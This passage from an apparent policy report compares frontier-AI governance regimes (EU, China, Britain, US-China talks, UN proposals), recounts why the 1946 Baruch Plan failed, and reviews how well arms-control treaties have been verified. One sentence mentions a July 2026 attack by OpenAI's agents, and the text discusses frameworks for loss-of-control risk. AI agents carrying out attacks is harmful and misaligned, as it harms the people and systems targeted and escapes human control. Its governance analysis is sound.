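| Start | August 2025 (duties), August 2026 (enforcement) | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

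For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. A $1 million fine would be 0.005% of its revenue, too little to change its decisions unless the bad publicity also hurt it.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice from July 2025. Most of the leading American companies signed it. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but the act still binds both companies.

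The Commission has had its enforcement powers for less than four months, and models released before August 2025 do not have to comply until August 2027, so it is too early to judge how strict it will be. The law also has permanent gaps. It does not cover military uses of AI or, for the most part, research before a model reaches the market. A company does not need approval to start training or to release a model. It could also keep a dangerous model out of Europe and use it elsewhere, where the Commission would have little power over it.

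### China

Under rules from 2023, China requires companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. By March 2025, 346 services had completed this process. Companies have also had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and an amended cybersecurity law that took effect in January 2026 calls for closer monitoring of AI risks.

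China's registration rules come closer to a licence than anything in American federal law, but they mostly cover the content a model produces. An official standard lists 31 risks that companies should test for, including banned political content, discrimination and privacy violations. A model could pass these tests and still be good at hacking or at helping someone make a pathogen.

The 2023 rules also exempt research and internal use if a company does not offer the service to the public in mainland China, and they set no limit on training. In September 2025 Chinese officials published a safety framework that covers the danger of losing control of AI, but companies do not have to follow it. China therefore has officials experienced in approving AI services, but no public system for approving the development of the most powerful models.

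### Britain

Britain has no law on frontier AI, but it has an expert testing body, the AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests models for several kinds of danger, often before release. Levi and colleagues consider its role more firmly established than the American government's, even though companies give it access voluntarily.

The institute can tell a company that its model is dangerous, but it cannot demand access to the model or block its release. Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models. In Persuasion, Miotti reported that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada had called for binding limits that could go as far as a ban on superintelligence.

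### Public defences

Governments have also begun to organise the defences that supporters of dispersed development want. In July 2026 the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies use AI to find software flaws, confirm them and decide which to repair first. Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) reports that the clearinghouse seems to be focusing initially on banks and other financial companies.

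Joining the clearinghouse is voluntary, even for operators of power stations and hospitals. The legal protections for companies that share information came from a 2015 law that Congress had extended only until 30 September 2026. The clearinghouse repairs existing software, whereas Peterson and colleagues want to replace that software with systems built on safer foundations.

Since September 2026, the European Union has required the makers of most digital products to report flaws that attackers are already using. From December 2027, makers must also design new products to meet security requirements and provide updates for them. This could improve many products over time, but it will do little for old ones still in use.

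### The United States and China

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026. After their meeting in Beijing in May, Trump said they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026). In Washington in September, they agreed to start a regular dialogue about AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

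Neither the US nor China has explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash.

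The article also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents getting into sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries. The other government would need a way to show that it had not ordered an attack. A channel might help even without a definition, because officials could still call when something frightening happened. But a vague agreement would let either side hide an embarrassing failure and claim it had no duty to report it.

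On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would also exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping humans in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

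The September agreement called for another exchange by November, and Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to AI technology.

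The most specific result concerned military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also includes the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi spoke more generally about keeping AI under human control.

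In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version goes much further, but it leaves unclear which actions are major and whether a person who approves a computer's recommendation in a few seconds counts as taking part.

On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a change for Trump, who had long argued that regulation would help China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. At the same press conference he said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, but Forethought's proposed international project would need half of its computing capacity outside the United States.

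### The United Nations and other countries

Other governments have asked for an arrangement that includes them. During the United Nations General Assembly in September, a group led by Finland and Norway published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) reports that the group included 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union, among them Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, while Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, reports 22 countries.

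The signatories want companies to publish their safety procedures and submit to mandatory testing and outside review. Governments would develop common standards and tell one another about serious incidents. The signatories also want the United Nations to consider creating a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. The new body would set standards, check compliance and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of ability.

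The United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and Britain did not sign. The United States and China matter most because they have most of the world's AI computing power. The signatories can still regulate what companies sell in their own countries, as the European Union already does, but they cannot inspect most of the places where developers train frontier models.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 independent experts to report each year on AI's risks and benefits. In September 2026, after the July attack by OpenAI's agents, the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". The panel can give governments a shared account of the evidence, but it has no power to enter laboratories or order companies to stop.

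Aguirre says that the day after this warning, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A day later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, lets governments exempt their national security work and has no inspectors. Leaders have also met at AI summits, most recently in India in February 2026, without agreeing on binding limits for frontier models. At the 2025 Paris summit, the United States and Britain refused to sign even a general declaration.

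Some countries are instead joining groups led by one of the two main powers. The United States leads Pax Silica, which coordinates technology supply chains, and China has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization. India has joined the American group but not the Chinese one. Neither group develops frontier AI jointly for its members.

### Nuclear energy and biology

Governments have much stronger institutions for nuclear energy. National regulators license reactors, a treaty forbids most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out more than 2,000 inspections a year. The system has gaps because a few states either never joined the treaty or withdrew from it.

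An international treaty bans biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A support office with a handful of staff helps member countries share information. Some countries license work with dangerous organisms. American laboratories, for example, have to register and accept inspections before they can keep certain listed pathogens. Such a list works well for known diseases but may miss a newly engineered pathogen.

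| | National licence | Worldwide treaty | International inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Yes, for reactors and nuclear materials | Yes, with a few states outside it | Yes |
| Biology | In some countries, for listed pathogens | Yes, for weapons | No |
| Frontier AI | Not for training; in China, for services offered to the public | No | No |

### The five frameworks and their nearest counterparts

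Each of the five frameworks has some counterpart in existing arrangements, though often a weak one. Licensing and audit has the most counterparts, because several governments already regulate private developers.

| Framework | Institutions it requires | Nearest thing in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An international authority that owns the dangerous work | A treaty, a jointly owned project, and shared control of chips and models | The UN scientific panel and the proposal for a UN standards body | A joint project, any transfer of ownership, and American and Chinese support |
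| A ban or slowdown until safety is shown | Limits on training, a register of chips, inspectors, and a body that judges safety | The US-China dialogue and incident channel, and American export controls | Any limit on training, a way to check it, and an agreed standard of safety |
| A national project run by the state | A state laboratory with strong security, independent oversight, and a rule for stopping | The Genesis Mission and the National Security Agency's tests | State control of frontier training, and a board that can halt it |
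| Private development under licence and audit | Approval before training and release, auditors with a legal right of access, and a regulator that can stop work | The EU AI Act, China's registration rules, the two state laws and the White House Accord | A licence for training in any of these places, and a federal regulator in the United States |
| Dispersed development with strong defences | Many developers, secure software, and public money for defences against attacks and disease | Competing companies, open models, GOLD EAGLE and the EU's software rules | Replacements for insecure old systems, and lasting funds for defences that companies have little reason to provide |

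## Why the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy failed

In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under the kind of international authority that no government has accepted for AI. The Soviet Union answered with its own plan, and the talks were deadlocked within about six months. If the talks failed because the American offer was badly designed, a better one might work for AI, but a better offer would have made little difference in 1946 if both powers simply wanted the bomb.

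### From Bohr's appeals to the American plan

Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944, wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt in July, and met Roosevelt in August. In the memorandum, he warned of an arms race after the war and called international control the only solution. He wanted countries to exchange scientific information fully, scientists to work together across borders, and governments to give some guarantee of common security. He did not explain who would inspect whom, what would happen to existing factories, or in what order countries would act. Ord credits Bohr with persuading Roosevelt, but Zaidi and Dafoe write that Bohr only thought he had made an impression and mainly left Roosevelt wondering whether he was a security risk.

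In September 1944 two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that other countries could catch up within four years. They advised the government to share the basic science, keep manufacturing and military details secret, and support international inspections. Stimson changed his mind several times about what to ask for in return. At first he hoped that the Soviet Union would liberalise its government in exchange for atomic information. By September 1945, when he was about to retire, he proposed instead that the Soviet Union agree not to build a bomb, while the West would share peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use its own bombs. He suggested no way to check these promises, and some who heard him thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb.

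Bush wrote the first plan with definite stages in November 1945. Countries would first share basic science, then admit United Nations inspectors and gradually exchange information about raw materials and factories. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Secretary of State Byrnes took a version of this plan to Moscow in December, and Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. But Byrnes had kept sceptical members of Congress out of his planning, and they worked against him afterwards. He had also left important passages about the stages out of his version, which upset Truman, and had to put them back.

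In March 1946, Oppenheimer and the other State Department consultants finished a detailed plan for an international authority that would own the dangerous work. Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present an American proposal to the new commission, and let him help shape it. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He appointed friends as his advisers, though they knew little about atomic energy, and Truman soon regretted choosing him.

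### The American and Soviet plans

Baruch presented *The Baruch Plan* (1946) to the commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the international authority but changed the earlier plan in ways that made it less acceptable to the Soviet Union. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect them. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources.

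Baruch also left much of the mining and refining to private companies, which the authority would license or inspect. This weakened the consultants' main argument for common ownership, because inspectors would again have to judge what each mine's owner meant to do with the ore.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a rival plan five days later. Countries would ban atomic weapons first and set up committees to exchange information and oversee the ban.

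| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet resources | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States could keep making them for most of the process | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Mines and factories | The authority would own or manage the dangerous ones and license or inspect the rest | No international ownership |
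| Punishment | International, with no veto | Each country would punish offenders under its own laws |
| Oversight | The authority | A committee under the Security Council, where the veto would apply |

Gromyko rejected the American plan on 24 July, according to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021). In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, arrived in New York sounding friendly, so American officials expected a mild speech, but he attacked both the plan and Baruch personally. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the talks as a debate in name only, because neither side changed its position in six months.

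At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's proposal with ten votes, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet government objected that the proposal did not prohibit the bomb. Token talks continued into 1948, but the United States and the Soviet Union had been working on bombs throughout. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, and by 1959 the two countries had built more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

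### Why the order of steps mattered

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to give up something valuable before the United States did. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, compared the negotiations to a card game. The Soviet Union's only two cards were its secrets about how far its research had progressed and how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States held bombs, working factories, long-range aircraft and bases around the world. Baruch was asking the Soviets to show both cards, after which the Americans would decide whether to keep playing.

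The survey would also have been impossible to undo, because the United States would still have known where the mines were if it later left the agreement. That information had military value, since American planners in the late 1940s knew so little about the Soviet Union that they had great difficulty choosing targets there. Several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union could build a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot suggested giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. Truman's government did not adopt this idea, but Soviet officials reasonably feared that inspectors might be helping to prepare an attack.

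The order of steps Gromyko proposed favoured the Soviet Union just as clearly. The United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could be confident that there was no secret Soviet programme. It was sending its soldiers home, and it relied on the bomb to offset a much larger Soviet army. The Soviet plan covered weapons but not the factories that made them, so the United States could probably have built more bombs if the agreement had collapsed, but it would have had none ready if it discovered cheating. Historians think the Soviet government did not expect the Americans to accept, and offered the plan mainly as propaganda.

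A fairer plan might have matched each Soviet disclosure with an American concession. For example, the United States could have stopped making bombs on the day the survey began. But the two governments would then have had to agree on what each concession was worth. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to give it up without getting much in return, while Stalin thought he could catch up.

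Baruch spent much of his effort on abolishing the veto, a less important issue. *Faces to the Sun*, a contemporary article in Time magazine, reported that delegates privately called his veto clause "unrealistic". Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war. The veto rules could neither stop them from fighting nor force them to. Baruch's public insistence on abolishing the veto may also have left him little room to compromise on it.

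The Soviet Union had good reason to care about voting rules, because it expected the United States and its allies to control any international body. The final vote was some evidence for this. A veto was its only protection against a hostile majority. Giving it more say over the authority's ordinary decisions might have reduced this fear without protecting countries that broke the rules, but Baruch did not look for a design that would do this.

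### Whether better diplomacy could have saved it

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes could each have been enough. These causes did not all have equal weight.

The two governments had conflicting interests from the start. The United States wanted to keep its bombs at least until it had controls it considered adequate, and some American officials thought the monopoly would help them in disputes over Europe and Iran. Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and most historians doubt he would have accepted any form of international control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would have gone ahead with the bomb. His testimony is important, but he was a diplomat recalling decisions that Stalin largely made himself.

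Distrust made these conflicts harder to settle. In February 1946 the public learned that Soviet atomic spies had been discovered, which reduced American support for sharing information, though historians disagree about how much the spying affected American policy. That same month the diplomat George Kennan sent his "Long Telegram" from Moscow, arguing that Soviet policy was expansionist and that cooperation would not work. Truman's decision to end wartime aid may also have encouraged Stalin to rely on his own strength.

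Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union tried very hard to get an agreement. By the middle of 1946 Truman had lost interest. Baruch thought his plan was already the most the United States could offer, and he preferred no deal to a compromise. American officials also wanted the public to blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. Records described in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable.

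Poor policymaking also contributed to the plan's failure. Vannevar Bush wrote in November 1945 that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized or so irregular". Congress was also arguing over whether the military or civilians should control atomic energy at home, and scientists who might have improved the international plan spent much of their time on that dispute. The dispute also divided politicians, because Republicans who sided with the military on domestic control tended to do so on international control.

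Better policymaking could have produced a fairer order of steps and more support in Congress, but it would not have removed Stalin's desire for a bomb or the American need to offset his army. Conflicting interests therefore seem a stronger explanation than incompetence. However, no American official ever offered Stalin a deal in which the United States gave up something important early on, so his answer to such an offer is unknown. The evidence that the 1946 plans would have failed is very strong, but the evidence that every possible plan would have failed is weaker because it depends heavily on guesses about Stalin.

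Some historians therefore see more room for agreement. Martin Sherwin, in *A World Destroyed* (1975), criticised Roosevelt and Churchill for choosing secrecy over Bohr's approach in 1944. At that time Stalin had not yet made the bomb a top priority, and the United States had no bombs to give up. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither government was willing to take the risks the other required. If so, braver leaders might have reached an agreement, though taking those risks may not have been wise.

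Zaidi and Dafoe consider other conditions that might have led to success, such as equal military strength or leaders who worried much more about an arms race, but they treat these as remote from the world of 1946. Equal strength would have made a balanced exchange much easier to find. When one side has bombs and the other has only secrets, each is likely to see taking the first step as surrender.

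### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states fail to limit their weapons because of what inspectors learn by accident. Distrust alone does not explain the failure, since a suspicious state can ask to inspect. But an inspector who visits a military base to look for banned missiles may also find out how to attack the base. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information than keep the deal.

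An invented example shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose a country gains 70 by cheating successfully and loses 30 if it gets caught. Inspectors then need at least a 70% chance of catching it to deter cheating, because at 70% the expected loss (0.7 × 30) equals the expected gain (0.3 × 70). The country gains 25 from an honest deal, minus the harm from any secrets that inspections expose.

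| Type of inspection | Chance of catching a cheat | Cost of exposed secrets | Host's net gain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 30% | 5 | 20 | The inspecting side refuses |
| Heavy | 90% | 40 | −15 | The host refuses |
| A better method | 80% | 15 | 10 | Both can accept |

If light and heavy inspections are the only options, there is no deal, even though both sides would like one. In Coe and Vaynman's model, paying the host to accept heavy inspections doesn't solve this. The exposed secrets tempt the inspecting side to attack, and the payment increases that temptation by making the deal worth less to that side. The better method works because it exposes less, so neither side has to become more trusting or generous.

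Without this trade-off in their model, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the host would have no reason to refuse even very intrusive inspections.

Some historical evidence supports the theory. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships because spies could easily see them under construction, but they reached no such agreement on aircraft or armies. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to visit them, but a visit could also reveal how Saddam's guards protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him,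 and its spies had already infiltrated inspection teams.

American and Soviet negotiators found something like the better method in the 1980s, when they wanted to ban intermediate-range land-based missiles, which were small and mobile enough to hide from satellites. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. For the 1987 treaty, the Americans devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

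These examples do not prove that the trade-off is always the real obstacle, because officials can claim to be protecting secrets when they don't want a deal. In the 1980s Soviet leaders decided that their military's objections to inspections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting its strength. Coe and Vaynman cite this as evidence that the perceived trade-off had become milder. It is also a reason to check whether a government's fears are justified before designing an agreement around them.

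In 1946 the fears on both sides were largely justified. The Soviet Union was so closed that foreign geologists and engineers would have learned much more than the location of its uranium. The United States had only about seven bombs in January 1946, and revealing this would have weakened its position. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspections that would have satisfied the Americans without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival. The consultants had hoped that international ownership would make inspection easier, but it also required foreigners to work permanently at some of the country's most sensitive sites.

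Better monitoring technology later made some agreements possible. A proposal to freeze American and Soviet nuclear missile forces failed in 1964, but a similar agreement succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it easier for each side to count the other's missiles. No such satellites existed in 1946. Attributing the 1946 plan's failure partly to poor inspection technology is more hopeful than blaming hostility alone, because governments can fund research into better inspection methods before they trust each other.

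### What carries over to AI

The failure of 1946 is a single case, and a different Soviet leader or American delegate might have changed the outcome. It also happened at an unusual time. A world war had just ended, people were ready to try new international institutions, everyone could see what the bomb had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the state owned the technology.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. These works repeatedly mention the same differences between the two technologies. AI is mostly software, which is harder to monitor than uranium. It changes faster than nuclear technology did, private companies develop most of it, and people disagree much more about how dangerous it is. AI also already has many civilian uses, whereas nuclear power stations were still a hope in 1946. *Dual Use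 Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for states that want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

Most of these differences would make an AI agreement harder. A government would have to take control of its companies' work before it could share that work with a rival, and it would have to act without having seen an AI disaster as obvious as Hiroshima. Even the destruction of two cities did not lead to an agreement in 1946, so a serious AI accident may not bring governments together either.

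Other differences favour international control of AI. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other than those of 1946 did, and that their interests conflict less. The claim about interests looks weaker after the 2026 chip disputes, but the United States and China still trade far more than the United States and the Soviet Union did. Today's powers also have satellites and decades of experience with arms control.

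Hatz argues that comparing atomic energy with AI can be useful even if the technologies are not closely alike. People can draw on the comparison for ideas about rivalry, mistakes to avoid and encouragement to consider ambitious institutions. The last use is the least convincing, because although serious officials' past support for an international authority is a reason to discuss one for AI, that support lasted only a few months and did not create one.

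The warning about one-sided plans is stronger because it does not depend on any special feature of uranium. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that a rival will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. Forethought's project, with its American majority and no founding role for China, has this weakness. So does Amodei's plan to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments while keeping advanced chips from China. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is less one-sided, since the United States and China would make the same promises and disclosures in its early steps.

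The trade-off between transparency and security also applies to AI, because it depends on what inspectors might learn rather than on the kind of weapon. An inspector who checks a data centre for a forbidden training run might see military work or a company's most valuable methods. Governments would need ways to check for forbidden activity without exposing the other work there.

The consultants finished their plan seven months after Hiroshima, and by the middle of 1946 Truman had given up on the idea. If public alarm about AI creates a similar opportunity, negotiators may not have time to invent inspection methods and work out a fair order of steps, so it would be better to have these ready beforehand.

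Enemies can sometimes control a dangerous technology together. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, nearly nineteen years after the first Soviet test. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only once each could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI until those powers agree on what a stable balance would look like and why restraint would benefit them.

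## Whether agreements between rivals can be checked and kept

Supporters of an international authority or a worldwide ban have to believe that hostile states can catch each other cheating and respond in time, which supporters of a national project mostly doubt. Both sides can find evidence in the treaties states have made since the late 1960s to control dangerous technologies. The provisions for verification in these treaties, which let members check on each other, have ranged from none to inspectors stationed outside a missile factory.

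### Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, five countries may keep their weapons but must negotiate towards disarmament, and all other members promise never to acquire any. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

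Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have to let the International Atomic Energy Agency account for their nuclear material. Its inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare the results with the plant's records, and use seals and cameras to check that nothing moves between visits. These checks reassure neighbours, but they probably aren't the main reason so few countries built bombs. Many never wanted them, and the United States protected some of the others. It also threatened to withdraw its support from South Korea and Taiwan to make them end secret nuclear work.

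Iraq cheated on its nuclear agreements in the 1980s. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the material it had declared at its main research centre, while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on enriching uranium in other buildings. The agency discovered the full programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more sites and lets them look for traces of undeclared work. Inspectors who returned to Iraq reported in March 2003 that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway, and its own investigators later reached the same conclusion.

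Inspectors caught North Korea much sooner, but it still built a bomb. In 1992 their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium work for eight years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the treaty a month later and tested a bomb in October 2006.

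This was a breakout, in which a state leaves or breaks an agreement and reaches the forbidden capability before others can respond. Other governments had nearly four years to respond but no good way to do it, because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul and because China did not want North Korea to collapse.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the country's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. This was meant to ensure that a breakout, the production of enough material for one bomb, would take at least a year. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began to exceed them a year later. In June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites later that month.

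Those attacks helped wreck the treaty's review conference in 2026. The United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks. On 22 May the conference's president announced that it had failed to reach consensus, the third conference in a row to do so, and called the result "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the two earlier conferences had also deadlocked over a single regional issue.

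The treaty and its inspections continue without an agreed document, so "disastrous" is probably too strong. The attacks may do more harm than the lack of a document, because a government that sees inspected sites bombed has less reason to tell inspectors where its own sites are.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons. But members who suspect a violation can do little more than consult each other or complain to the UN Security Council, where the great powers have a veto.

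The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it from the start. It employed tens of thousands of people in a weapons programme, much of it hidden inside Biopreparat, which claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The West learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

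Negotiators spent the late 1990s on a plan for inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating while exposing the secrets of its companies and defence research.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, watched members destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The United States destroyed the last of its stock in July 2023. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical factories. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none has ever done so.

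Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In 2017 a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators held the government responsible. Russia then used its veto to end the investigators' mandate. Other members imposed a mild penalty in 2021, taking away Syria's vote in the treaty organisation. After the Syrian government fell in 2024, international officials said there might be more than 100 chemical weapons sites, several times as many as the government had declared.

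Inspectors are also much better at finding tonnes of a chemical weapon than grams of it. In September 2017 they confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stock of chemical weapons. Less than six months later, someone used a Russian-designed nerve agent to poison a former spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed the Russian government, which denied it.

### American and Russian arms limits

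The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles in 1972. They relied on satellites to check compliance, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar in Siberia that broke a treaty on missile defences. The Soviet government admitted the violation six years later and took the radar down. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The United States left that treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

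New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Each had around 12,000 at the height of the Cold War, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). The two countries inspected each other's bases and exchanged more than 25,000 notices about their weapons. The pandemic interrupted the inspections in 2020, and Russia suspended them during its war in Ukraine.

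New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had offered to keep its main limits for another year, but Trump never formally replied. Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which has about 600 warheads, compared with roughly 4,000 each for the United States and Russia. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said the two governments were not talking about the subject at all.

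On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi promised to discuss nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). However, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates. This omission might be a small concession or might mean nothing.

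### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful of these agreements is the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Its members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as those used in refrigerants and spray cans. They restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes.

Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production, but anyone can also measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018, American government scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal factories, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. This worked without requiring any member to admit inspectors, but scientists took about five years to notice the cheating.

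### Good verification or low stakes

These agreements might have worked because members could see cheating, or because members weren't giving up much.

| Agreement | How easily others could see cheating | What members gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Easily at declared sites, poorly elsewhere | The bomb, which many members had never wanted |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Hardly at all | Weapons that most armies, but not the Soviet one, thought unreliable |
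| Chemical Weapons Convention | Easily for large stocks, poorly for small ones | Weapons of limited use against a well-equipped army |
| American and Russian arms limits | Easily for missiles and bombers | Weapons beyond those each side needed to retaliate |
| Montreal Protocol | Easily, after a delay | Chemicals with affordable substitutes |

The biological and chemical weapons treaties offer the best evidence on whether arms agreements hold because of inspections or because countries have little need for the weapons. Most armies could do without either kind of weapon, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological arsenal after joining the biological treaty, while Russia destroyed about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under the chemical treaty. This suggests that inspections help, but the evidence is not very strong because the Cold War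 had ended by the time the chemical treaty took effect, and Russia had less use for the weapons.

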